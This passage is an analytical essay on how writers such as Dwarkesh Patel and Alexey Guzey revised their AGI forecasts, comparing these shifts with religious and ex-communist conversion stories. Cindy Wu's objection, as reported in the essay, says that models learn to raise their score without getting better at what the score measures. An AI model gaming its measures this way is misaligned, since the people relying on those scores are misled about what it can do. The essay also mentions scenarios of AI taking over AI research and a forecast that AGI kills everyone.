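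Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that speed without extra chips takes nine times as much labour. With other plausible inputs, her range is four to nine times as much. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more work.

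Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, and Cotra thinks this fits her estimate surprisingly well. But the staff's own estimate is weak support. In May 2026 METR criticized an earlier survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, partly because previous research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

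Patel's other figures come from the companies themselves. OpenAI reported that the 10% of its researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This measures AI use, which could grow much faster than the researchers' discoveries. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. That is closer to what Patel needs to know, but its meaning depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

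### From theorems to AI research

All this shows at most that AI research has sped up. Patel relies mostly on AI's progress in mathematics to argue that AI will soon do the research itself. In 2023, he recalls, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, a handful of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

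Patel had once asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that know so much about so many fields don't connect what they know and make discoveries. They now do this constantly in mathematics. As with Hinton and jokes, machines had done something Patel had publicly said they could not do.

His argument from mathematics to superintelligence has five steps:

1. AI is already extremely good at well-scoped problems whose answers can be checked.
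2. AI research consists largely of such problems.
3. AI will therefore soon match the best human AI researchers, even if it still can't learn on the job.
4. Automated researchers will fit many years of progress into one.
5. That progress will be general, so the resulting models will learn as flexibly as people and soon surpass them at everything.

The comparison with theorem-proving works best for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A researcher changes the training recipe, trains a model, and measures its loss on text it has never seen. A lower loss means better predictions. An AI agent could try one change after another and keep those that lower the loss, without a theory of why they work.

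Patel illustrates this with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that a technique called attention would help networks train in parallel and pass information across long texts. If Douglas is right, the field lacked someone persistent enough to combine known ideas, and AI has lately been very good at this in mathematics.

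In June 2025 Patel used the same kind of example to reach the opposite conclusion. He noted that OpenAI took two years after GPT-4 to release o1, its first reasoning model, although the training method looked simple in retrospect. He took this as a warning that even simple ideas require a lot of work to engineer, debug and separate from the alternatives. By 2026 coding agents could do much of that work, so he could reasonably draw a different lesson.

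### Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that AI was starting to automate proof, but that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel quotes this and agrees that progress has been greatest where answers are easy to verify. But he replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord doubted.

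He also thinks Ord's point matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a proof is often valuable because of the ideas needed to find it. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, describes a similar view among mathematicians. His *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes giving academic credit for explanations of where ideas come from, because machines can now produce proofs without adding to anyone's understanding. An AI company, by contrast, is happy with a training recipe that works even if nobody knows why.

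This reply is convincing for ordinary improvements but less so for continual learning, which Patel thought would take until about 2032. In 2025 he saw "no obvious way" to add it to existing models. Before an AI can search for a solution, someone has to turn "learns a job as people do" into a problem with a measurable answer, and doing that well means asking a good question.

Checking an answer may also take much longer in AI research. A computer can verify a formal proof without an experiment, but a researcher has to train a model to find out whether a training recipe works. Training a small model takes little compute, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and large training runs use scarce chips for weeks or months. Patel's old test for continual learning was whether an AI video editor would know his preferences after six months. Nobody can run that test thousands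 of times in a year, though shorter tests might predict the result. In 2025 he similarly expected AI to be slow to learn to use computers, because it would have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. In June 2026 he and Sanderson discussed why real-world tasks don't fit into the environments in which AI companies train their models.

Some research work may not be well-scoped. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6, released in 2026. That is about six times the old pace, while METR's central estimate is two times. If AI did all the well-scoped work instantly but didn't speed up the other work, research would go six times as fast only if the other work had taken no more than a sixth of the time. So nearly all of AI research, not just most of it, would have to resemble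 proving theorems, unless AI also speeds up the rest.

### What became of the old objection

Eleven days after the essay, Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a recorded conversation with Max Farrens, his general manager. A reader named Jim had asked, "do you have a real job where you use this stuff", and said that he had one himself and wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described. Patel replied that he uses AI every day and that whether he has a real job is "debatable". He added that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn makes them less productive.

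He still thinks this objection applies to today's models. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he says, "but it can't be my video editor". He describes current models as worse than people at almost everything, and he thinks anyone who expects GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work is totally wrong. But he no longer assumes that people must solve continual learning before AI can improve explosively. He now expects AI without continual learning to become good enough at AI research to find a way to provide it.

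Jim's experience is therefore weak evidence against the new forecast, which doesn't depend on AI being good at Jim's job. Patel's critics blamed his lack of practical experience both when he doubted that AGI was near and when he came to believe it was. In the earlier case, Miessler's *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* argued in effect that Patel was too doubtful because he hadn't used the tools enough, which Miessler called a "skill issue".

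Cindy Wu, another critic, made the more serious objection that choosing a good measure is most of the work of building AGI, because models learn to raise their score without getting better at what it is meant to measure. Companies also need data that models can learn from. Patel replied that the field already has good measures. Besides the loss, he suggested testing how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and whether an AI trained only on pre-1700 material could work out general relativity.

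The video-game test is promising because it measures how fast a model learns, and Patel thinks models learn too slowly. The loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, is easier to measure but less informative, because a model can get better at predicting text without improving enough at anything people want from it. In 2025 Patel told the Limitless Podcast that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had made mostly by training a bigger model to predict text, apparently "didn't pass muster", partly because bigger models cost more to run.

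On data, Patel describes an experiment that he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, ran with up to about $100,000 of computing. They compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else, so Patel expects AI to be able to as well.

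This weakens Wu's objection for pre-training on text, but less so for work that people seldom write down. In 2025 Patel himself argued that AI companies had no large stock of data on how people use computers, and the same is presumably true of how an editor gradually learns a client's taste.

### Erdil's longer forecast

Three days after his reply, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. In his introduction, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In the conversation, Erdil says "10-20%" over the next three years.

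Erdil mainly doubts a software-only singularity, in which AI finds ways to do more with a fixed supply of chips and data, and so gets better at finding further improvements. This would have to continue through many orders of magnitude, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year, which counts somewhat against him. But computing power would also grow during that year, so faster progress wouldn't show how far improvements in software alone could go.

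His median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Yet he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the end of 2027. If he is right on both counts, AI could do very well on something close to one of Patel's measures more than a decade before it can do everything that people do. (Beating a game is easier than learning it as quickly as a person does, so this wouldn't refute Patel.)

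Patel noticed that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than he had expected. Both think even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion is reason enough for society to have a serious plan. Patel's essay has dates but no probability, so readers can't tell how far he is from either of them.

### Help from people who already believed it

Patel thanks three people for working with him on significant parts of the writing and research. One of them, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote *AI 2027*, which argued for something very similar more than a year earlier. Larsen's help doesn't weaken Patel's argument, but a reader shouldn't count the essay and *AI 2027* as two forecasts that independently agree.

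Patel had also encountered most of this argument 17 months before he adopted it, in two comments on the June 2025 essay. A co-author of *AI 2027* wrote that their only serious disagreement with Patel was about continual learning. The co-author expected AI to speed up AI research first, so that a discovery that seemed likely in 2032 would come years earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, added that AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

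He heard more of it in the months before he changed his mind. On September 11, 2026, he published *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and *Noam Brown*, released six days later, covered what progress in mathematics implies about automated AI research. Patel says debates on and off the podcast helped change his views. Such conversations are a good way to find out that an objection is weaker than it seemed, but many of the people he talks to work in AI or have long expected it to advance quickly.

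### A story or an argument

Patel's essay has some parts of a conversion story. He calls his new belief "a wild claim" that he didn't hold a couple of months earlier, and he offers to show how his thinking changed. He was also a credible former doubter, because he had published a well-known case for doubt, which is listed first among the top posts on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. Since the earlier essay was so popular, he probably didn't drop its conclusion to attract readers.

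But most of Patel's case doesn't depend on his change of mind. METR's estimate, the results in mathematics and the comparison with AI research would be just as strong coming from someone who had been a believer since 2020. Lawson's account is different, because its main evidence is what happened to Lawson. Patel's former doubt does add a little to the argument he accepted in the autumn of 2026, because it shows that someone who knew a serious objection well no longer thinks it rules out an early date.

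He also changed his mind less than "doubter" suggests. If his even bet on 2032 implied about a 37% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, and "I now expect" means 70%, his odds rose from about 3:5 to 7:3, a factor of four. That is a large update, but far smaller than the factor of 361 implied by Bengio's published ranges. METR's report and a year of unexpected results in mathematics could justify it, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had already written that anyone who made a major update because of the report must have been mistaken before.

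The earlier essay was better in that its prediction is easier to check. Anyone will be able to tell in 2028 whether AI can do a small business's taxes, but there is no agreed test for when AI matches the best human AI researchers.

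## Writers who changed their minds more than once

Dwarkesh Patel's AI timelines lengthened when he used language models and shortened again when he argued about them. Alexey Guzey, a blogger who used to work on reforming scientific institutions, has changed his mind more often. In 2024 he planned an essay called "why i no longer believe in AGI". Then he remembered that he had already changed his mind "like 5 times" and had no idea what he would believe in a few years. He thought it would be more honest to describe all the changes and add later ones as they happened, so he published *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*.

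He described his latest turn separately in *Why I believe in AGI (again)*, which seems to date from the middle of 2025. Together the two accounts give this history:

| When | What he came to think | The reason he gives | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | AGI is decades away | Machine-learning courses seemed unconcerned with how intelligence works | Evidence, but mostly intuition |
| 2019 | AGI may be closer | AI beat top players of the video games Dota and StarCraft 2 | New evidence |
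| Later in 2019 | AGI is far off after all | A video argued that the StarCraft program won by speed, not strategy | New evidence |
| August–November 2022 | AGI is imminent | DALL-E and an early version of GPT-4 amazed him | New evidence and mood |
| Summer 2023 | AGI isn't coming soon | ChatGPT wouldn't follow simple instructions | New evidence, perhaps mood |
| 2024 | "AGI" may not be a coherent idea | Intelligence is only ever the ability to solve specific problems | New definition |
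| 2025 | AI is well on the way to AGI | ChatGPT understands, creates and summarizes | Mostly mood, some new evidence |

He attached no probabilities to these views, so nobody can calculate whether they moved more than the evidence justified.

### How he came to believe

In the autumn of 2022, Guzey helped to start an experiment that might have slowed his changes of mind. He and Jacob Buckman wanted to know whether a neural network could learn what it means to be good at chess. They planned to train a network to imitate players with Elo ratings of 1000, 1100 and 1200, then ask it to play like someone rated 1300. It could do so only if it had learned that a higher rating means a stronger player. Guzey expected this to work and Buckman didn't. Guzey left after a few weeks because friends in AI safety convinced him that it was wrong to do research that might make AI more capable. Buckman finished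 the project and found that it didn't work, as he had expected, but Guzey dismissed the result.

In November, Guzey got access to an early version of GPT-4, cried when he first used it, and became convinced that GPT-5 would be AGI. It was reasonable to give GPT-4 more weight than a chess experiment, but by his own account he had also stopped listening. When Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, suggested there was a 20% chance that AGI was not a coherent concept, Guzey thought this was the most ridiculous thing he had ever heard. Two years later he held a similar view.

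He also avoided evidence that might have changed his mind back. In 2020 a video by Yannic Kilcher had persuaded him that GPT-3 was mostly recombining stored text. In 2022 he thought about rewatching the video, but he felt anxious that he might be wrong and put it off until late 2023, after he had stopped worrying about AGI.

In January 2023 Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher, gave Guzey several arguments that transformative AI would be very hard to achieve, and Guzey decided never to speak to him again. Wang and a co-author made those arguments in an essay, which Guzey called excellent after he lost his belief. Wang has since become a believer. In his 2025 letter, he describes feeling the wave of AI crash over him after five years in the field. jdahl introduces an interview about the letter in *AI's Reluctant Believer*.

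### How he stopped and started again

Guzey spent part of 2023 at OpenAI, hoping to work on AI safety. In May and June he kept telling ChatGPT not to give up when it failed at a task, but he could not get it to keep trying. He decided that language models were "yapping Chinese rooms", a reference to a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. His experience was fair evidence about the ChatGPT of 2023 but little evidence about later models. By the end of 2025, Paul Ford was watching Claude Code work for an hour at a time.

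In 2024 he objected that "solving intelligence" is meaningless because there are only specific problems to solve. This is a claim about what a word means, so no new model could have refuted it.

He gives three reasons for believing again: ChatGPT understands what it reads, reasoning models are creative, and ChatGPT summarizes texts extremely well, which he considers a robust measure of intelligence.

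His main example of understanding is a logic puzzle with a trivial solution. In September 2024 he laughed at a post that showed OpenAI's o1 model missing it. The following April a newer model, o3, made the same mistake, then solved the puzzle when he asked it to read the question more carefully. That request hinted at a catch, so the success is weaker evidence than an unaided solution would have been. A better example is a set of difficult questions about one of his own essays. ChatGPT could not have seen the questions before, and it answered most of them correctly. His evidence about summaries is thinner. He asked a very smart friend and ChatGPT for the main point of a piece he was writing, and only ChatGPT got it right.

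The argument about creativity concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, trained partly in this way, won a game with the help of a move that a human had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Guzey argues that reinforcement learning finds original solutions wherever it works, and that reasoning models now apply it to language. His examples include video games, yet in 2019 he had concluded that DeepMind's StarCraft program, which learned partly by playing against itself, had no strategic depth. The program even attacked rocks because it had copied human players' accidental clicks.

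Guzey then asks why he needed convincing in 2025, when GPT-3 had shown the same signs of understanding in 2022. He answers that he had "basically a nervous breakdown". He had expected AI to transform or destroy the world within three to five years, OpenAI had fired him, and he could do nothing about it. For most of 2024 he barely used ChatGPT and paid attention only to news that AI was failing. That October he began to suspect why he was avoiding the subject. In January 2025 he took another job at OpenAI and started dating a woman who used ChatGPT for about 12 hours a day. He says the job and the girlfriend got him "emotionally unstuck".

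Guzey also noticed that he was reading the same evidence differently. He used to laugh at models for saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, but he now thinks this is a reasonable answer, because section 9.11 of a book comes after section 9.9. If he could explain the answer equally well whether the model was stupid or clever, it should hardly have changed his view in either direction.

The word "again" in his title is a little misleading, because he did not return to what he believed in 2022. He still rejects the idea of general intelligence, and offers himself as a counterexample because he can't multiply 328 by 572 in his head. He now expects smooth progress from tools that depend on being useful to people. He thinks the date of AGI no longer matters, since AI products have begun to pay for AI research. One commenter doubted this because OpenAI was still losing money on many subscribers.

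### What a single essay would have left out

In 2024 Guzey planned an essay that would have made a persuasive deconversion story, about believing in imminent AGI, going to OpenAI and coming away disillusioned. His 2025 essay, about a skeptic who used to laugh at ChatGPT, would be an equally persuasive conversion story to readers who didn't know his earlier views. Both could be accurate in every detail without showing that he tends to hold such views only briefly. He has changed his mind five times in eight years, or about once every 19 months, which is a good reason to expect him to change it again.

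Readers can also check a writer's later account against what he wrote at the time. In 2024 Guzey wrote that the "single biggest datapoint" for him was that he had used GPT-4 constantly while coding and not at all since he stopped coding. He took this to show that language models were no use for research or serious writing. A year later he explained that he had stopped using ChatGPT because he could not face thinking about AI. If that is right, his best evidence against the models was a result of his distress.

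But the later explanation is incomplete too. According to the record, he had stopped believing in a sudden takeoff by August 2023, and OpenAI didn't remove him until October. His removal may have kept him away from new evidence in 2024, but it can't have caused his first doubts.

Guzey's record has the same weakness as other accounts written after the event. It includes some dated material, such as predictions he wrote down in December 2022, but he assembled it in 2024, when he was a doubter. He calls those predictions "insane, in retrospect" and says he should have taken the chess result more seriously. If he had been a believer in 2024, he might have described 2022 as the year he saw clearly. He lists reasons to dismiss his views, including that he may have become skeptical to cope with failing to join an AI company, a suspicion his 2025 essay largely confirms.

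### Losing the belief that AGI is near

A story about losing belief can have the same parts as a conversion story. Richard Meadows's *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* (2025), on his blog Deep Dish, opens by saying that he had been a doomer "long before it was uncool", since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016. Meadows mentions his old belief to show that he understands what he is rejecting, much as converts to AI mention their old doubts to show that they aren't gullible.

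An argument about agency changed Meadows's mind. Living things act to keep themselves alive, for example by keeping their blood pressure within a safe range. A language model has no such condition to maintain, so Meadows thinks it can imitate an agent but can't want anything. He also thinks it can't create new explanations, an ability that the physicist David Deutsch believes sets people apart from other animals. Meadows concludes that AGI is not close, partly because his definition requires a true AGI to have desires of its own. But a machine without desires might still do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and Meadows himself expects AI to flood the market with cheap labour.

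After hundreds of people responded, he answered them in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. He called his argument about agency "more like a strong hunch" and softened his argument about speed. He had suggested that even a very fast AI would have to wait for physical experiments, but he now thought it could get a long way by reasoning from existing books first. He wrote that he had "probably shifted slightly closer to the doomer camp".

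Meadows says Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" got him interested in agency. Constantin no longer stands by the essay. Her argument relied mostly on doubt that machine learning would acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence, and she now expects the industry to create real minds sooner or later. Readers who were impressed by Meadows's reversal should give some weight to hers, though it doesn't refute his argument.

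Writers of conversion stories present their earlier doubt as a mistake and their amazement as insight, while former believers reverse this. *A Bear Case*, a forecast posted on LessWrong in March 2025, says models often seem clever because they have an appealing personality or because people read good ideas into vague answers. In a comment below it, someone who appears to be its author recalls seeing GPT-3.5 in 2022 and being unable to imagine further progress that didn't lead straight to superintelligence. By 2025 the commenter thought everything since had been "window dressing".

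The author predicts that AGI will arrive in roughly 5 to 15 years, through a method not yet found, and will then kill everyone within a year. The author also says that the rest of the forecast might be invalid if AI solves mathematics, but didn't expect that to happen. Mathematicians still have plenty to do, but AI is much closer to meeting that condition since it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

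### A programmer who calmed down

Alex Selimov feared for his job rather than for humanity. *From AI doomer to handwriting code again* describes how he joined LinkedIn to promote a start-up idea and read there every day that AI had made programmers obsolete. He used Claude Code daily and found it decent for his work but not very good for his more innovative projects. He saw no sign that teams of agents could replace developers, so he assumed he lacked the skill to use them. He has two children and is the family's only earner, and his anxiety grew for months.

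His turning point was reading how Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer he respected, used AI without claiming it would replace people. He then read more critics and decided current AI can't replace a good developer, and he leans toward thinking future AI won't either. Like many converts, he ends by telling readers who still feel as he did to put their anxiety to use.

Lawson changed his mind because of what the tool did for him, but Selimov's experience with it stayed much the same throughout. He discounted that experience because other people were enthusiastic, then came to trust it again because others were skeptical. Some of the skeptical writing he read was not strong evidence. One METR article suggested that AI doesn't improve productivity, but METR's own later experiment leaned the other way.

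His decision to keep writing code by hand doesn't depend on who is right. He reasons that if AI stops improving, employers will want people who can write robust code, and if it keeps improving, he will at least have better taste and can learn to manage agents later. This argument is weaker in the future he used to fear, in which nobody needs to hire him for either skill.

### Keeping a log

Many people have changed their AI timelines more than once. 80,000 Hours describes how people became much more excited about AI in early 2025 "and then changed their minds back again", before timelines shortened once more in 2026. Writers can record each change in a log without making any one of them the climax.

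An essay about changing one's mind can also report little change. Jenner, in *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, lists changes since he began a PhD in AI safety but says that overall his views "haven't changed radically". People rarely publish a whole essay to say that. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* borrows his format. Its author now expects AGI sooner than they did in 2018, but also expects a slower takeoff once it begins. Someone who worries mainly about a sudden takeoff could find the second change reassuring, so the two changes would be hard to fit into a story about becoming alarmed.

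Logs are most useful when the writer makes each entry before knowing what will happen. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published forecasts for the year in January and scored ten of them five months early. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. As news came in of AI proving dozens of theorems, Planned Obsolescence first judged that this forecast had clearly failed, then checked and found the case more ambiguous. Someone relying on memory would probably have kept the first impression.

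*Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, on Daniel Miessler's blog, collects ten years of his claims and grades them with an AI system he built. The page warns readers to assume that the system is biased. When he and the system disagreed, the stricter grade stood.

### Whether they ended up better informed

Guzey's 2025 view has held up better than his two previous ones. He had expected GPT-5 to be AGI, but in late 2026 Patel was still complaining that GPT-6 couldn't edit his videos. In 2024 Guzey wrote that language models were not at all useful for research, and two years later they were solving famous problems in mathematics. His 2025 view avoids both mistakes, perhaps because he had made them himself. But everyone had more evidence by 2025, including people who had never changed their minds.

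Guzey seems to have learned something about himself from his earlier reversals. In October 2024 he asked whether he was avoiding the subject for emotional reasons, and then did something about it. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a LessWrong dialogue from July 2025, similarly wondered whether his views would "once again prove highly variable based on who I talk to". Guzey's views also shifted with the people around him, first the friends and conference-goers who expected AGI soon and later the girlfriend who used ChatGPT all day. People who have changed their minds only once have had less chance to notice such a pattern.

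These writers are too few to show whether people who change their minds repeatedly make better forecasts. They also all chose to publish, and others may have returned to an old view without telling anyone. A fair comparison would need dated probabilities from many people who changed their minds once and many who did so several times. Guzey, Selimov and Meadows gave none, and Meadows says only that his probability of doom "dropped off a cliff".

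## How these stories resemble religious and political conversion stories

In 2024 Alexey Guzey explained why he had stopped using ChatGPT. In 2025, once he believed in AGI again, he gave a different explanation. Religious and political converts also revise their accounts of the past, and people have long argued about how far to trust those accounts.

### Religious testimony

The most influential conversion story in Western Christianity is in the *Confessions*, which Augustine wrote around the year 400, when he was a bishop in North Africa. As a young man he had prayed for chastity, "but not yet", and he spent years close to becoming a Christian. In 386 he was weeping in a garden in Milan when he heard a child's voice chanting "take up and read". He opened a copy of Paul's letters, read a verse condemning drunkenness and lust, and says his doubts vanished at once. The several philosophical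 dialogues he wrote in the following months don't mention the garden, so historians still disagree about how much of the scene he shaped later.

In seventeenth-century New England, applicants to a Puritan church had to describe their conversion to the congregation as evidence that God had saved their souls. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* cites the literary scholar Patricia Caldwell, who studied these accounts. The congregation had already heard many of them, so even a completely sincere applicant had good reason to learn what a convincing one sounded like.

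*The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), by the psychologist William James, divides conversions into sudden and gradual ones. A sudden conversion separates a person's earlier life from the later one "in the twinkling of an eye" (James, quoted in Snow and Machalek's *The Convert as a Social Type*, 1983). But James thought many sudden conversions had developed for a long time outside the person's awareness. Several of the AI accounts fit this. Geoffrey Hinton said he had "suddenly" switched his views, but he also described a slow realization over a month. For programmers, though, some of the suddenness came from the tools, which passed a threshold of reliability and could surprise even someone with no hidden doubts.

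### How converts rebuild the past

The sociologist David Snow spent a year and a half among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose followers chant before a sacred scroll. He and Richard Machalek summarize how converts talked about their earlier lives with a phrase from two other sociologists: "then I thought ... now I know". One couple had believed they were happily married until they began to chant, and then found "many illusions" between them. Snow knew some converts well enough to tell that they often exaggerated their pasts and sometimes made things up. Snow and Machalek don't think the converts meant to deceive anyone. The converts were judging the past by what they now took to be true, as everyone does to some extent.

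The demands of storytelling explain part of the resemblance. McKinnon points out in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that a story has to begin with something wrong, or there is nothing to tell. Someone who has joined a church therefore looks back for the troubles that led there, and almost everybody can find some. The same person would choose different events in a job interview or a divorce petition.

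Sociologists have sometimes mistaken the usual plot of a conversion story for the causes of conversion. In 1965 John Lofland and Rodney Stark published a theory of conversion based on the Unification Church, which they called the Divine Precepts. They concluded that future converts had felt unusually strong and lasting frustration, had searched for a religious answer and had then reached a turning point. McKinnon objects that any good story about joining a church would follow the same sequence. Lofland and Stark had no comparison group of equally frustrated people who never joined, so they could not tell whether frustration made conversion more likely.

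Religious groups also teach their members which story to tell. James Beckford found in 1978 that Jehovah's Witnesses gave the main role in their conversion stories to the Watchtower Society, the organization that directs them. They described recognizing the truth slowly rather than in a flash of inspiration, as the Society's teaching would lead one to expect. The neo-pagans in another study that McKinnon mentions said they had always been pagan, although most had previously practised another religion.

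Programmers can learn how to describe their first good week with a coding agent from one another's posts, though no church teaches them. The phrase "November inflection" gave them a shared date for changes that had taken some of them a year. Groups also differ in what they count as a good turning event. Programmers describe a finished piece of software, researchers describe a result that contradicts their own papers, and journalists describe what well-placed people told them. All these events may have happened, but a programmer who was actually persuaded by a friend's enthusiasm might still tell the story about the software because other programmers would find it more respectable.

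Conversion stories about AI are much easier to check than religious ones. Warburg, in *Theorising conversion*, notes that outsiders rarely record a religious conversion as it happens, so researchers have to rely on what converts say later. She calls Beckford's conclusion a much-needed warning against trusting those accounts uncritically. Most of the writers on AI had blogs, columns or podcasts before they changed their minds, so readers can compare their conversion stories with what they said at the time. Nolan Lawson, for example, already thought Claude Code was powerful months before the date his conversion story gives for leaving "toys" behind.

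### The ex-communists

The best-known political conversion stories of the twentieth century are about leaving a movement. *The God That Failed* (1949), edited by the British politician Richard Crossman, contains what The New York Sun's *Conversion Experience* calls "confessional writings" by six authors who had supported Soviet communism and given it up. Arthur Koestler's chapter describes two conversions. The first came in 1931, when he was reading Marxist books and felt that "something had clicked in my brain". The universe seemed to fall into a pattern, and he seemed to have an answer to every question. The second was his break with the party seven years later.

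Oppenheimer's *Why Did Whittaker Chambers Leave the Communist Party?* describes how Chambers published communist short stories in 1931, briefly edited the American party's literary journal, and then became a spy for the Soviet Union. He broke with the party in 1938 and later accused Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of having worked with him. In his autobiography, *Witness* (1952), Chambers wrote that the final conflict would be "between the Communists and the ex-Communists". The Italian novelist Ignazio Silone, one of the six authors of *The God That Failed*, recalled saying almost the same thing to a communist leader as a joke.

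Ex-communists claimed special authority because they had seen communism from inside. Koestler told anti-communists in Britain and America that people like him were "the only people on your side who know what it's all about". Others agreed, and when the magazine *American Heritage* printed Decter's *Great Deception*, its introduction said that few writers who had never been Communists were qualified to discuss how the movement worked.

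Isaac Deutscher, a historian whom the Polish Communist Party had expelled in 1932, reviewed *The God That Failed* in *The Ex-Communist's Conscience* (1950). He wrote that ex-communists "know least what it is all about". He argued that most of the book's six contributors had been on the literary fringe of the party, and that their anger kept them from understanding what had happened to them.

Deutscher also described how ex-communists' views tend to change. At first they break with the party in the name of communism, because they think a bureaucracy in Moscow has betrayed it. Later they decide that communism itself was the problem, and end up defending everything they once opposed. Deutscher calls such a person "an inverted Stalinist", who still sees the world in black and white but has changed sides. As a communist, this person saw no difference between fascists and social democrats, and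 now sees none between Nazism and communism.

Koestler had admitted some of this himself. He wrote that when someone renounces a creed, the memory of it becomes "tainted and rancid", and that he had tried and failed to recapture his old mood. This is a good reason to distrust his description of what the party felt like in 1931. It has much less bearing on whether Stalin's regime was murderous. Koestler was right that it was, and Deutscher did not deny it. Deutscher was also a counterexample to his own generalization, since he had left the party and written a serious biography of Stalin.

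In a 1953 essay in Commonweal, the political theorist Hannah Arendt drew a distinction that allows for people like him, between *former* Communists and *ex*-Communists. Former Communists have left the party behind, and their membership is just a fact about their lives. Communism is still central to the lives of ex-Communists, but now as the enemy. Arendt took the idea partly from Chambers, who proudly called himself an ex-Communist and defined one as somebody who had broken "unconditionally" and knew why.

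Arendt thought ex-Communists had kept the party's habits. "One cannot fight a dragon, we are told, without becoming a dragon," she wrote. They still saw history as a battle between two sides and believed they knew how it would end. They still called liberals too stupid or cowardly to see what they were doing, but now accused them of heading for communism instead of helping capitalism. They also informed on people.

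Her husband, Heinrich Blücher, who had fought alongside German communists as a young man, read *Witness* before she did. He thought that Chambers's allegations were correct and that Chambers had been forced to become an informer. The distinction is hard to apply here, because a man who knows about a spy ring has something to report whether or not he is obsessed with his past. Baehr (2014), in *The informers*, calls it "problematic" and says Arendt never made clear when informing on fellow citizens is justified. Chambers may have had all the habits of mind that Arendt disliked, but Blücher seems to have been right about the allegations. The American Mind's *Witness to a Crisis*, which is sympathetic to Chambers, describes Hiss as a Soviet agent, and most historians of the case now agree.

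### Who has been inside what

Ex-communists such as Koestler and Chambers could defend their testimony about communism by pointing out that they had been party members. This defence is less useful to people who have come to believe in AGI. A former skeptic knows first-hand why people doubt that AGI is near, which helps in answering doubters but gives the writer no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

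Hinton's position was closer to Chambers's. He left Google after ten years, knew how the technology worked, and could speak more freely once he had gone. Even he could report only on what companies had built so far. Guzey's story is the nearest match to those in *The God That Failed*. He believed that AGI was imminent, worked at OpenAI, and gave up the belief. His inside knowledge of models that wouldn't follow instructions went out of date within about two years. Koestler's knowledge of the party lasted longer because he was describing the past.

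Deutscher's charge that converts keep the same habits after switching sides fits some writers on AI. Guzey was as quick to dismiss evidence for AGI in 2024 as he had been to dismiss arguments against it in 2022. Lawson is more like one of Arendt's former Communists. He uses the tool he once dismissed, makes no forecasts about AGI, and doesn't call people who still write code by hand fools.

### Comparing the stories part by part

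The verse Augustine read and the books Koestler read changed how the two men explained almost everything. Snow and Machalek think this is typical of converts, who replace many explanations with one. The Nichiren Shoshu members, for example, used to blame their problems on parents, schools or society, but came to blame themselves for every problem. The turning events in stories about AI usually have narrower effects. Hinton changed his estimate of a date because a model could explain a joke, and a year of better tools changed how Lawson worked. Matt Shumer is more like Koestler, since he drew a conclusion about every profession from an app that tested itself.

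Converts may resist by doubting a claim or by failing to act on one they already believe. When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio resisted in the first way by searching it for failures, as anyone testing a claim should. Augustine, in the garden, resisted in the second way. He already thought Christianity was true but could not bring himself to live by it. Bengio had also been through this, since he understood the argument about losing control of machines in 2019 but continued his research for another three years. The second kind of resistance is normal among born-again Christians in Venezuela and Malawi, according to studies that McKinnon describes. They had always taken Christian belief for granted, and they converted by starting to live by it. A conversion is better evidence about AI when the writer looked hard for counterevidence and found none than when the writer finally acted on an old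 belief, which is mostly evidence about the writer.

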